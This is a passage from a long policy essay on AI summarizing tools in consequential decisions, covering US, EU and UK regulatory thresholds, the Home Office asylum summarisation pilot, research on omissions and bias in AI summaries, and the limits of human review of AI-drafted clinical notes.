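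Colorado's law leaves a large gap in health care because it exempts most uses by organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including most clinics and health insurers. If the knee patient lived in Denver, neither the clinic's scribe nor the insurer's summary would trigger the duty to explain the refusal. Colorado also exempts medical devices under federal oversight, but the HIPAA exemption can also apply to tools that aren't devices.

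California's privacy regulations, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, use a narrower test. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it and any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) cited California's higher threshold when it asked Colorado to narrow its rules.

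A score that a trained reviewer weighs against other evidence is unlikely to meet that threshold. But a reviewer who has authority over the decision and never looks at the other evidence isn't "involved" in California's sense, so even a summarizing tool might fall under the rules if a business lets staff read only the summary. The business could argue that the employee, not the summary, made the decision. The rules also don't cover small companies that meet neither the size nor the data thresholds in the state's privacy law. Unlike Colorado's, their list of decisions does not include insurance or public benefits.

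### How employers applied New York City's test to themselves

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an automated employment decision tool must commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

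Under the city's rules, that phrase applies only when an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgment. The law therefore applies if an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if all three get equal weight, even though the score may still decide who gets the job. Under the same rules, transcribing an interview or converting a résumé from a PDF does not produce a simplified output. A prose summary probably doesn't either, unless it contains a rating or recommendation.

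Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that a recruiter's discretion kept their tools out of scope. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because an employer doesn't have to publish its reasons for deciding it isn't covered.

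Officials had trouble with this too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are unconfirmed because the auditors did not establish how each company weighed its tools' outputs. The law remains in force, and its record suggests that a threshold based on how much a tool's output counts in a decision is hard to enforce when only the employer knows how much it counts.

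### When medical software is a device

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must support health professionals rather than patients, and must let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

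The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions in a January 2026 revision of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

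This test considers how much reliance the maker intends and the design allows. A doctor who never opens the supporting evidence does not turn the software into a device. Makers can therefore apply the rule before they sell, as they need to, but it leaves out users' actual habits, which mattered in the SCHUFA case.

An AI scribe that only drafts notes usually falls outside American medical device law because the same statute excludes administrative software, along with many electronic record functions that their maker doesn't intend to interpret records for diagnosis or treatment. British regulators similarly exclude scribes that only summarize a consultation for a clinician to review.

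The two countries differ more over a scribe that also suggests diagnoses. In Britain, suggesting diagnoses makes it a medical device, even if a doctor reviews every suggestion. In the United States, the maker may avoid device status by showing the doctor the reasons for each suggestion and meeting the other conditions. The FDA's approach assumes that doctors who can check the reasons won't rely too heavily on the suggestions.

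### One summarizing tool under each test

Suppose an employer uses a program that summarizes each job application in half a page of prose. In the first case, a recruiter reads both the application and the summary. In the second, the recruiter reads only the summary. In the third, the program adds the words "poor match" and the recruiter rejects the applicant on that basis alone. The table assumes that each law covers the employer, which means it is a federal agency under the "principal basis" test and a large enough company in California.

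| Test | Recruiter also reads the application | Recruiter reads only the summary | Recruiter relies on "poor match" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Not covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
| US federal "principal basis" | Generally not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| California, from January 2027 | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
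| New York City | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

The laws mostly lead to the same result in the first and third cases but differ on the second, where the tool gives no rating but determines what the recruiter knows. The federal test covers that case because the summary supplies the whole justification for the decision. The Colorado and New York City laws probably don't cover it because the tool only produces a summary, even if that summary omits the one qualification that would have got the applicant an interview. The EU AI Act's filter would probably produce the same result in all three cases because it does not depend on the recruiter's habits.

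If a clinic bought the same program to summarize patients' records, what the doctor usually read would not affect whether the program counted as a medical device in Britain or the United States.

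## What an AI summary changes in the evidence

An AI summary can change a decision through its mistakes, but also through its selection and wording of facts, even when they are all true. An official who reads only the summary can't weigh a fact that the AI left out.

### Two accurate summaries of one interview

Suppose a man who is seeking asylum gives this answer in his interview:

> The police came to my brother's shop in March and asked for me. I was out. I think it was about the leaflets, but they didn't tell him why. I went to stay with my aunt for three weeks, maybe longer. Then I spent two nights at home with my mother before I left the country, and nobody came. My cousin says the police went back to the shop in April.

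One program summarizes the answer like this:

> Police asked for the applicant at his brother's shop in March. He then stayed with his aunt for three weeks or more. According to his cousin, police returned to the shop in April.

Another program produces this:

> Police visited the applicant's brother's shop in March but gave no reason. The applicant later spent two nights at home, where nobody came for him, before leaving the country.

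Both summaries are accurate. The first suggests that the police were still looking for him, and the second that he could safely sleep at home. Most of the difference comes from which facts each program kept, but some comes from emphasis. "Gave no reason" makes the visit sound more routine than "asked for the applicant". Both programs also omitted the leaflets, the only hint of a political motive. Refugee law protects people who fear persecution for particular reasons, such as their political opinions, so this omission could matter more than anything in either summary.

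Mentioning the leaflets can cause other problems. "Police sought him over political leaflets" turns his guess into a fact and adds the word "political". He may then look dishonest if an official later finds that he doesn't know why the police came. "He went into hiding at his aunt's home" adds an inference, because he said only that he stayed there. "He claims that police asked for him" is literally true but suggests doubt. A program could keep all of an answer this short, but a real asylum transcript can be more than 50 pages long.

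### Care records that differ only by gender

A program's choice of facts can also depend on details that should make no difference, such as a person's gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarized both versions at six length settings. Two were from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) and two were older (BART and T5).

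Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Gemma did, and tended to describe men's needs more directly. In one pair of summaries, the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent "despite her limitations". Gemma used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women.

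The average difference was smaller than the difference in these pairs. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms for men than for women, and about 8% more mental-health terms. Rickman also checked for invented diagnoses by looking for 54 medical terms in summaries of records that didn't contain them. The four models together did this 18 times in nearly 1.6 million opportunities. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would therefore have missed almost the whole problem, which was that Gemma left out or softened things that were true of the women.

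Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary understates her needs could get less care. Rickman did not test whether this happens, and an in-person assessment may correct the first impression. The study also used short texts of 200 to 500 words from one local authority, and fairly small models.

People also change evidence when they summarize it. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, reports that Gemma recast women's problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, which does not match Rickman's main results. Gemma used more mental-health terms for men, and BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more often for women. The commentary also concludes from the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision, and that still seems right.

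### Research findings that lose their limits

Officials and doctors also rely on summaries of general evidence, such as medical trials. These summaries often turn a finding about one group of patients into a claim about everyone with the condition. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, without mentioning the dose, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

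That example is from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The paper counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who it applied to, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, first when the models were asked only for a summary and then when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

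| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction worsened the results of every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

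The measure depends partly on grammar, and a broad conclusion can be correct. It may be reasonable to say that coffee "does not increase" irregular heartbeats even if the trial's report used the past tense. But someone who asks for a summary of a study probably wants to know what that study found, and whether the result applies more widely is a separate judgment.

Comparisons of AI and human summaries have had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. However, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and found fewer fabrications in them. It also questions some of this evidence, partly because models used as judges may favor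 their own output. Without an AI summary, an official might skim a long file and miss something important.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on models from 2026. *Generics in science communication* (2026) surveyed people and models, including the newer ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified general statements for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly disliked them. This evidence is indirect because the survey recorded the model's stated preference and did not test its summaries.

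### Whether readers decide differently

A summary that alters its source affects the person it describes only if it changes what somebody does. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane et al., 2025) tested this with product reviews. The AI summaries differed in sentiment from their sources in about 26% of cases. Seventy people then read either original reviews or AI summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read a summary said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original.

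This gap of 32 percentage points shows that a summary can change a choice, but not that a typical one does. The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that four models turned negative reviews into positive summaries only about 1% to 2% of the time. Changes from positive to neutral were more common. Most of the models were small, and the best-known, GPT-3.5-turbo, is now very old.

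The direction of the change also varies across studies, so we can't assume that AI summaries lean the same way on every subject. *Soft Deception by Design*, a study of hotel reviews, found that AI summaries made the sentiment more positive, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

Better evidence about newer models comes from medicine, though it concerns AI analyses of a case, not summaries. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training or experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing exam. The participants then read an AI analysis and could change their answers. The analyses helped overall, raising accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 2.8% of cases, on average across the models.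 The rate was 2.4% with GPT-5.1, 1.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of these harmful switches followed analyses that gave the correct answer. One participant changed a correct answer about a patient with earwax because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, even though the patient reported hearing well. Cheng and colleagues attribute such cases to wording that makes one possibility stand out. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some participants might have switched anyway.

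### The exemption for "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews

The EU AI Act treats AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, and the European Commission's draft guidelines extend this to earlier steps, such as analyzing what an applicant said in an interview. But the draft's examples of exempt preparatory tasks include transcribing interviews, translating the transcripts and producing "neutral summaries for the file".

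A summarizing tool loses this exemption if it advises on next steps, suggests an outcome, assesses credibility, adds something the applicant did not say or links the applicant's statements to the law. These limits all cover what a tool might add and not what it might leave out, although omission was the main problem in Rickman's study and in both summaries of the invented interview.

No summary can meet the conditions in two other examples from the same part of the draft, which are much stricter about omission. Filing software for asylum cases, like the visa office's, stays exempt only if it doesn't rank or omit documents. A tool that extracts location data from an applicant's phone must provide all of it, without preferring one piece to another.

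The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the draft's general approach. The European Commission says a tool materially influences an examination if it draws on the substance of a live case to prioritize evidence. A program that keeps the cousin's report about the police and drops the two nights at home arguably does this, even if nobody designed it to. The word "neutral" is presumably meant to exclude such summaries, but the example gives providers no way to tell whether a summary is neutral.

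Still, there is a reasonable case for exempting some summaries. Officials already work from notes, and a plain guide to a long transcript may help them find a passage they would otherwise miss. The draft's example covers both a tool that gives two lines on each page of the transcript, with page numbers, and one that produces a single paragraph for the whole interview, though the first would carry much less risk.

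### The Home Office's pilot

The Act doesn't govern asylum decisions in Britain, but the Home Office, the ministry that makes them, uses a tool much like the one in the European Commission's example. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns interview transcripts into short summaries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units between May and October 2024. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. In total, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

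On average, officials who had the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. Users said that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, which could explain how they saved time without skipping evidence. But reviews would also be faster if some officials read the transcript less closely. The evaluation also relied on officials' own records of their work.

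Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. That is mildly reassuring, but the pilot did not show what would happen if officials also received the summaries that the specialists removed.

Users had doubts even about the summaries that passed. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. Some users said this reduced the time they saved.

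The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between other groups. Evaluators interviewed 11 officials to find out whether they relied too much on the tool, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions. Their answers are weak evidence, since people often don't know what has influenced them. A more direct test would have been to give the same case to some officials with a summary and to others without one, but the evaluation did not do this.

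### The rollout and the legal challenge

In April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris answered a question about error rates with the figures from the 2024 pilot, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Asylum*. Eight days later, he announced that the summarizing tool was in operation. He said that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that the tool cannot decide one.

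In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the tools, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that officials don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Even an official who reads the transcript may write the decision from the summary without comparing the two.

The early results from live use look worse than the pilot's. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. The comparison with the pilot's 9% is uncertain because the Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, and the sample may not be typical. Specialists checked every summary in the pilot, but Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants the tool suspended, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that they checked only 0.3% of those generated between April and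 July. Officials therefore received nearly all of these summaries unchecked by specialists.

Applicants can't make up for this. They may correct their interview transcript, but they never see the summary, as Illingworth points out. The Home Office also doesn't tell them that it has used AI. If a summary omitted the leaflets from the invented interview, the man could confirm that his transcript was correct and still have no chance to object to the omission.

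The Home Office has not publicly named the model behind the tool, but Open Rights Group, which obtained internal documents, identifies it as GPT-4o. If so, the older experiments become more relevant, because Peters and Chin-Yee tested ChatGPT-4o, and newer models' better performance wouldn't help an applicant whose interview is summarized by an older one. Their results are for medical abstracts, however, and don't give an error rate for asylum interviews.

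In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who concluded that the Home Office's use of AI was probably unlawful. One of their main points, as quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, is that the tools "create new text" for the official to consider rather than just indexing existing text. The opinion is not a court ruling, but Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* says that it opens the way to challenges by applicants.

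The borders inspectorate has asked the group for more information while it chooses next year's inspection topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that the tools only help officials navigate interview records and policy information, and that it has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

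### Can neutrality be specified and measured?

A provider can require every sentence in a summary to cite a passage in the transcript, then check whether the passage supports it. This would catch most invented facts and many added inferences, such as "went into hiding". It would also make the summary easier to use, judging by the complaints in the Home Office's pilot.

Omission is harder to check because someone first has to decide what a complete summary contains. For an asylum interview, a sensible checklist would include whom the applicant fears and why, what has happened so far, and whether the applicant could live safely elsewhere in their country. These items matter because of refugee law. The European Commission's draft withdraws the exemption from a tool that links an applicant's statements to the law, so a provider that used such a checklist to prevent omissions might make its tool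 high-risk. Without the checklist, the provider would keep the exemption more easily but have less control over what the tool left out.

Tone is difficult to score too. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured slanted emphasis and omission in news summaries by 27 models, and often found more of it than in summaries written by people. Agreement on the labels in their expert sample was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for dispute. Simple sentiment scores can also mislead. Alessa and colleagues' example of a summary changing a review's sentiment is a mixed tablet review that ends with the buyer returning the tablet. Their method rated the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary seems fair given the return.

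A provider also cannot make summaries neutral just by telling the model to be neutral. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 to be unbiased and to preserve the source's sentiment, the share of news summaries with changed sentiment fell only from 21.9% to 21.0%, and the share for product reviews rose slightly. Newer models may follow this instruction better, but a provider would have to test that on the material its customers use.

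Rickman's method of swapping one characteristic and comparing the results answers a narrower question more clearly. A provider could change an applicant's nationality or religion where it is irrelevant to the claim, and see whether the summary changes. But a program that dropped every applicant's account of the police would pass this test, because the omission would be the same for everyone.

The most useful test would measure decisions by having officials decide a set of closed cases again, with some officials reading only the transcript and others also reading a summary. The results would have to be compared case by case, because overall approval rates can hide changes. Suppose officials would grant 50 of 100 claims from the transcripts alone, and the summaries lead them to refuse ten of those and grant ten others. The approval rate would still be 50%, but 20 claims would have a different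 outcome. Officials also disagree with one another when they read the same transcript, so the test would need to measure that disagreement first and count only disagreement beyond that level as the summary's effect.

A provider could run such a trial before selling its tool if an asylum authority lent it old files and some officials' time. The trial would show how much a particular summary changed decisions under particular working conditions, and the result might not hold once officials got used to the tool. But it would be much better evidence of neutrality than the provider's description of what the tool is meant to do.

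## Why human review lets errors through

Low risk tiers usually rest on the claim that a person checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it, although in the EU a provider can't lower its system's tier just by adding a reviewer. Reviewers catch some errors, but in the studies that have measured this with doctors, the doctors missed half or more of the errors that mattered.

### What checking requires

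A reviewer needs something to check a sentence against. The knee patient's doctor can use memory, or the transcript if the scribe keeps one. Memory fades, and experts told Healthcare Dive that doctors should review notes while the visit is still fresh. Even a fresh memory may not help if the patient's remark was unclear. A human note-taker might ask what the patient meant, but an AI scribe records one meaning without flagging the ambiguity, so the doctor reads a definite statement and has no reason to question it.

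Checking also takes up time that the tool is supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that concluded doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply to a patient's message than they would spend writing their own. A doctor who checks quickly enough to save time may not be checking thoroughly.

The reviewer must also know enough to recognize a mistake and have the authority to correct it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. The claims handler in the knee case has only a summary, may know little about knees and can't amend the clinic's note.

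### Faulty drafts that doctors sent

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested review directly by giving 20 primary-care doctors 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The other two missed emergencies. One was a possible blood clot, and the other was a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug.

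At least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

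The doctors knew that no real patient was waiting, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention dropped because most drafts were fine. If so, doctors might miss an even larger share of errors in a clinic where faulty drafts are rarer than in the study, where they made up more than a fifth of the total.

Doctors who review real drafts often keep most of the text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Individual physicians changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the AI-written words, with a median of 9%. Few changes can be consistent with careful review, because a good draft needs little editing and fixing an error may only require restoring a missing "not". Physicians evaluated 356 of the notes and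 found 94.7% free of significant errors, but they could have missed the same kinds of errors as in ordinary review.

How doctors edit AI drafts also matters. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts themselves and told the model how to change others. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing by hand, but it was less precise and introduced new errors.

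There is also evidence that clinicians do not automatically approve AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. But discarding an unhelpful draft is easier than finding a wrong sentence in a helpful one.

### Are omissions harder to see?

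A reviewer can question a fabricated statement because it is on the page, but the doctor has to think of the knee patient's breathlessness to notice that it is missing.

AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate clinical notes and made a flawed version of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. They measured how well AI judges distinguished the flawed note from the accurate one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one was missing. Making the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the two methods that did this still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

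The evidence on people is less clear. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But that comparison used very few drafts, and the omissions were missing warnings that a doctor could infer from the patient's message on the screen. Omissions are probably harder to catch when a doctor reviews a consultation note from memory, but Biro's results don't show this.

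People miss many omissions in AI summaries, even with the source in front of them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare summaries with the original documents, highlight important missing content and edit the summaries. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. A busy doctor who hasn't been told what to look for would probably find fewer.

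In other reviews, software flagged source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary. Together, the clinicians and the software found 79.0% of the omissions in about the same time. But this figure counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags. For long documents, the software had to flag between 62% and 72% of the source sentences to meet its target, which is not much better than having the clinician read everything.

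Reviewers also disagree about what a summary should include. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately judged ten possible omissions in each of 25 AI summaries of hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. Some of what one reviewer "misses" is therefore content that another would have left out on purpose.

### Automation bias and attempts to reduce it

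Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. It affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict accuracy in a hospital.

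People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 trained physicians could choose to consult a language model's advice. Those offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice that included errors scored 73.3%. The experiment had no untrained group, so training may still have helped somewhat.

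Warnings have had better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light warning for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped. The traffic-light warnings came from three other language models, so they would be less useful for errors that such models also miss, such as omissions from a note.

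The benefit of explanations is less clear. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance but reduced it when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

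*Trusting the Tool* says that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation can also work. With an AI scribe, the doctor would have to write a full note before reading the draft. Writing down only the few most important facts first would take less time, and might have kept the remark about the stairs from being lost.

Links from each statement in an AI summary to its source should make checking easier, but only if people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that readers may instead treat the links as a sign of credibility, and cites a study in which people rarely clicked them. The effort of checking probably matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A link that opens the exact passage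 therefore seems more promising than one that opens a 50-page transcript. Neither link would lead a reader to a passage the summary left out.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. Green thinks the policies also make flawed tools look acceptable, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise struggle to defend, and that when an error gets through, the frontline employee takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it. Green also says overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

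Human review does catch many errors. The doctors in Biro's study caught about a third, and specialists in the Home Office's pilot removed 9% of the asylum summaries before officials could use them. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Removing the reviewers would make all of these systems worse.

But that reply doesn't answer Green's point about legitimacy. If review catches a third of the errors, a regulator should treat the tool as having two thirds of its original error rate. Instead, regulators often don't ask for an error rate at all because a person reviews the output. Green's argument is weaker when reviewers have enough time and access to the source and the agency has tested their review, because the agency then knows roughly how much protection it is getting.

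### After the signature

The doctor who was at the appointment and the person who later reads the signed note are both "humans in the loop", but they can catch different errors. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 acted or simulated consultations, and two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who made such a call knows that no examination took place. A specialist who reads the note six months later has little reason to doubt an examination that a colleague has signed for, unless the note also mentions the telephone.

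Someone who reads the text later may not know that AI wrote it, and probably can't tell from the style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which 49 health professionals read ten messages by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They identified 73% of the AI messages but only 50% of the doctors' messages. A reader who distrusted everything that sounded like AI would also distrust a lot of human writing. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to recognize.

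A later reader can catch an error by checking with the patient, as the surgeon could by asking about stairs. A reader who can't do this may mistake several copies of one error for independent confirmation. A physician at the hospital system NYU Langone told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that it is easy to copy and paste text without realizing what an error in it might lead to later.

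### Estimating how many decisions an error affects

A simple model shows how these factors combine:

affected decisions = outputs × defect rate × share missed in review × reuses per output × chance that the defect changes the decision

A "reuse" here means a later decision that relies on the output. The table gives illustrative figures for an invented group of clinics over one year.

| Term | Illustrative figure | What researchers have measured |
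|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100,000 notes | Easy to count |
| Defect rate | 5% | Several studies, with very different results |
| Share missed in review | 60% | A few small studies |
| Reuses per output | 2 | Apparently not measured for AI notes |
| Chance that the defect changes the decision | 2% | Apparently not measured for errors in signed AI notes |

The scribe produces 5,000 defective drafts, and doctors sign 3,000 of them without fixing the defect. Later decisions rely on those notes 6,000 times. If the defect has a 2% chance of changing each decision, it changes 120 of them. Nobody knows the actual chance, and the result depends heavily on it. The total would be 12 at 0.2% and 600 at 10%.

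Even the defect rate is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a defect and who is looking. Physicians in the 2024 pilot found significant errors in about 5% of the notes they evaluated. Fox and colleagues' test of three scribes found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, and *One note in three* (2026), the companion paper on that test, reports omissions in 15.4%. A broader definition raises the rate by including more trivial errors, which are less likely to change a decision. Multiplying the 31.3% by a chance of harm estimated for serious errors would therefore give far too high an estimate of harm.

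The terms also affect one another. Suppose a better model halves the defect rate to 2.5%, but doctors come to trust it so much that they miss 90% of the defects instead of 60%. The number of changed decisions then falls only from 120 to 90. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer that Healthcare Dive cites, warns that doctors may put less effort into review as they rely on scribes more.

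Multiplying averages can also hide where the harm is. Suppose a fifth of the notes concern seriously ill patients. These notes have a defect rate of 15% and are reused six times each, while the other notes have a defect rate of 2.5% and are reused once each. The averages are still 5% and two reuses, but the number of changed decisions doubles to 240 because the defects are concentrated in the notes that people use most.

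Sorin and Klang ask researchers to find out whether information was correct when somebody reused it, whether anyone had corrected it by then, and whether it affected care. The answers would supply most of what the model lacks. A hospital could start by checking a sample of signed notes against the recordings it still has, then trace each error through later letters, orders and claims.

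## Clinical notes after the doctor signs

An AI scribe's draft becomes part of the medical record when the doctor signs it. Other clinicians and other software then use it as the account of the consultation. Most research on scribes examines the draft, and researchers know much less about the later effects of its errors.

### From conversation to draft

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains that a scribe works in stages, each using only the output of the one before. First, a microphone in a phone or computer picks up the sound in the room. Anything nobody says aloud is lost at this point. If a doctor presses on a patient's knee, sees him wince and makes no remark, the finding won't be in the draft.

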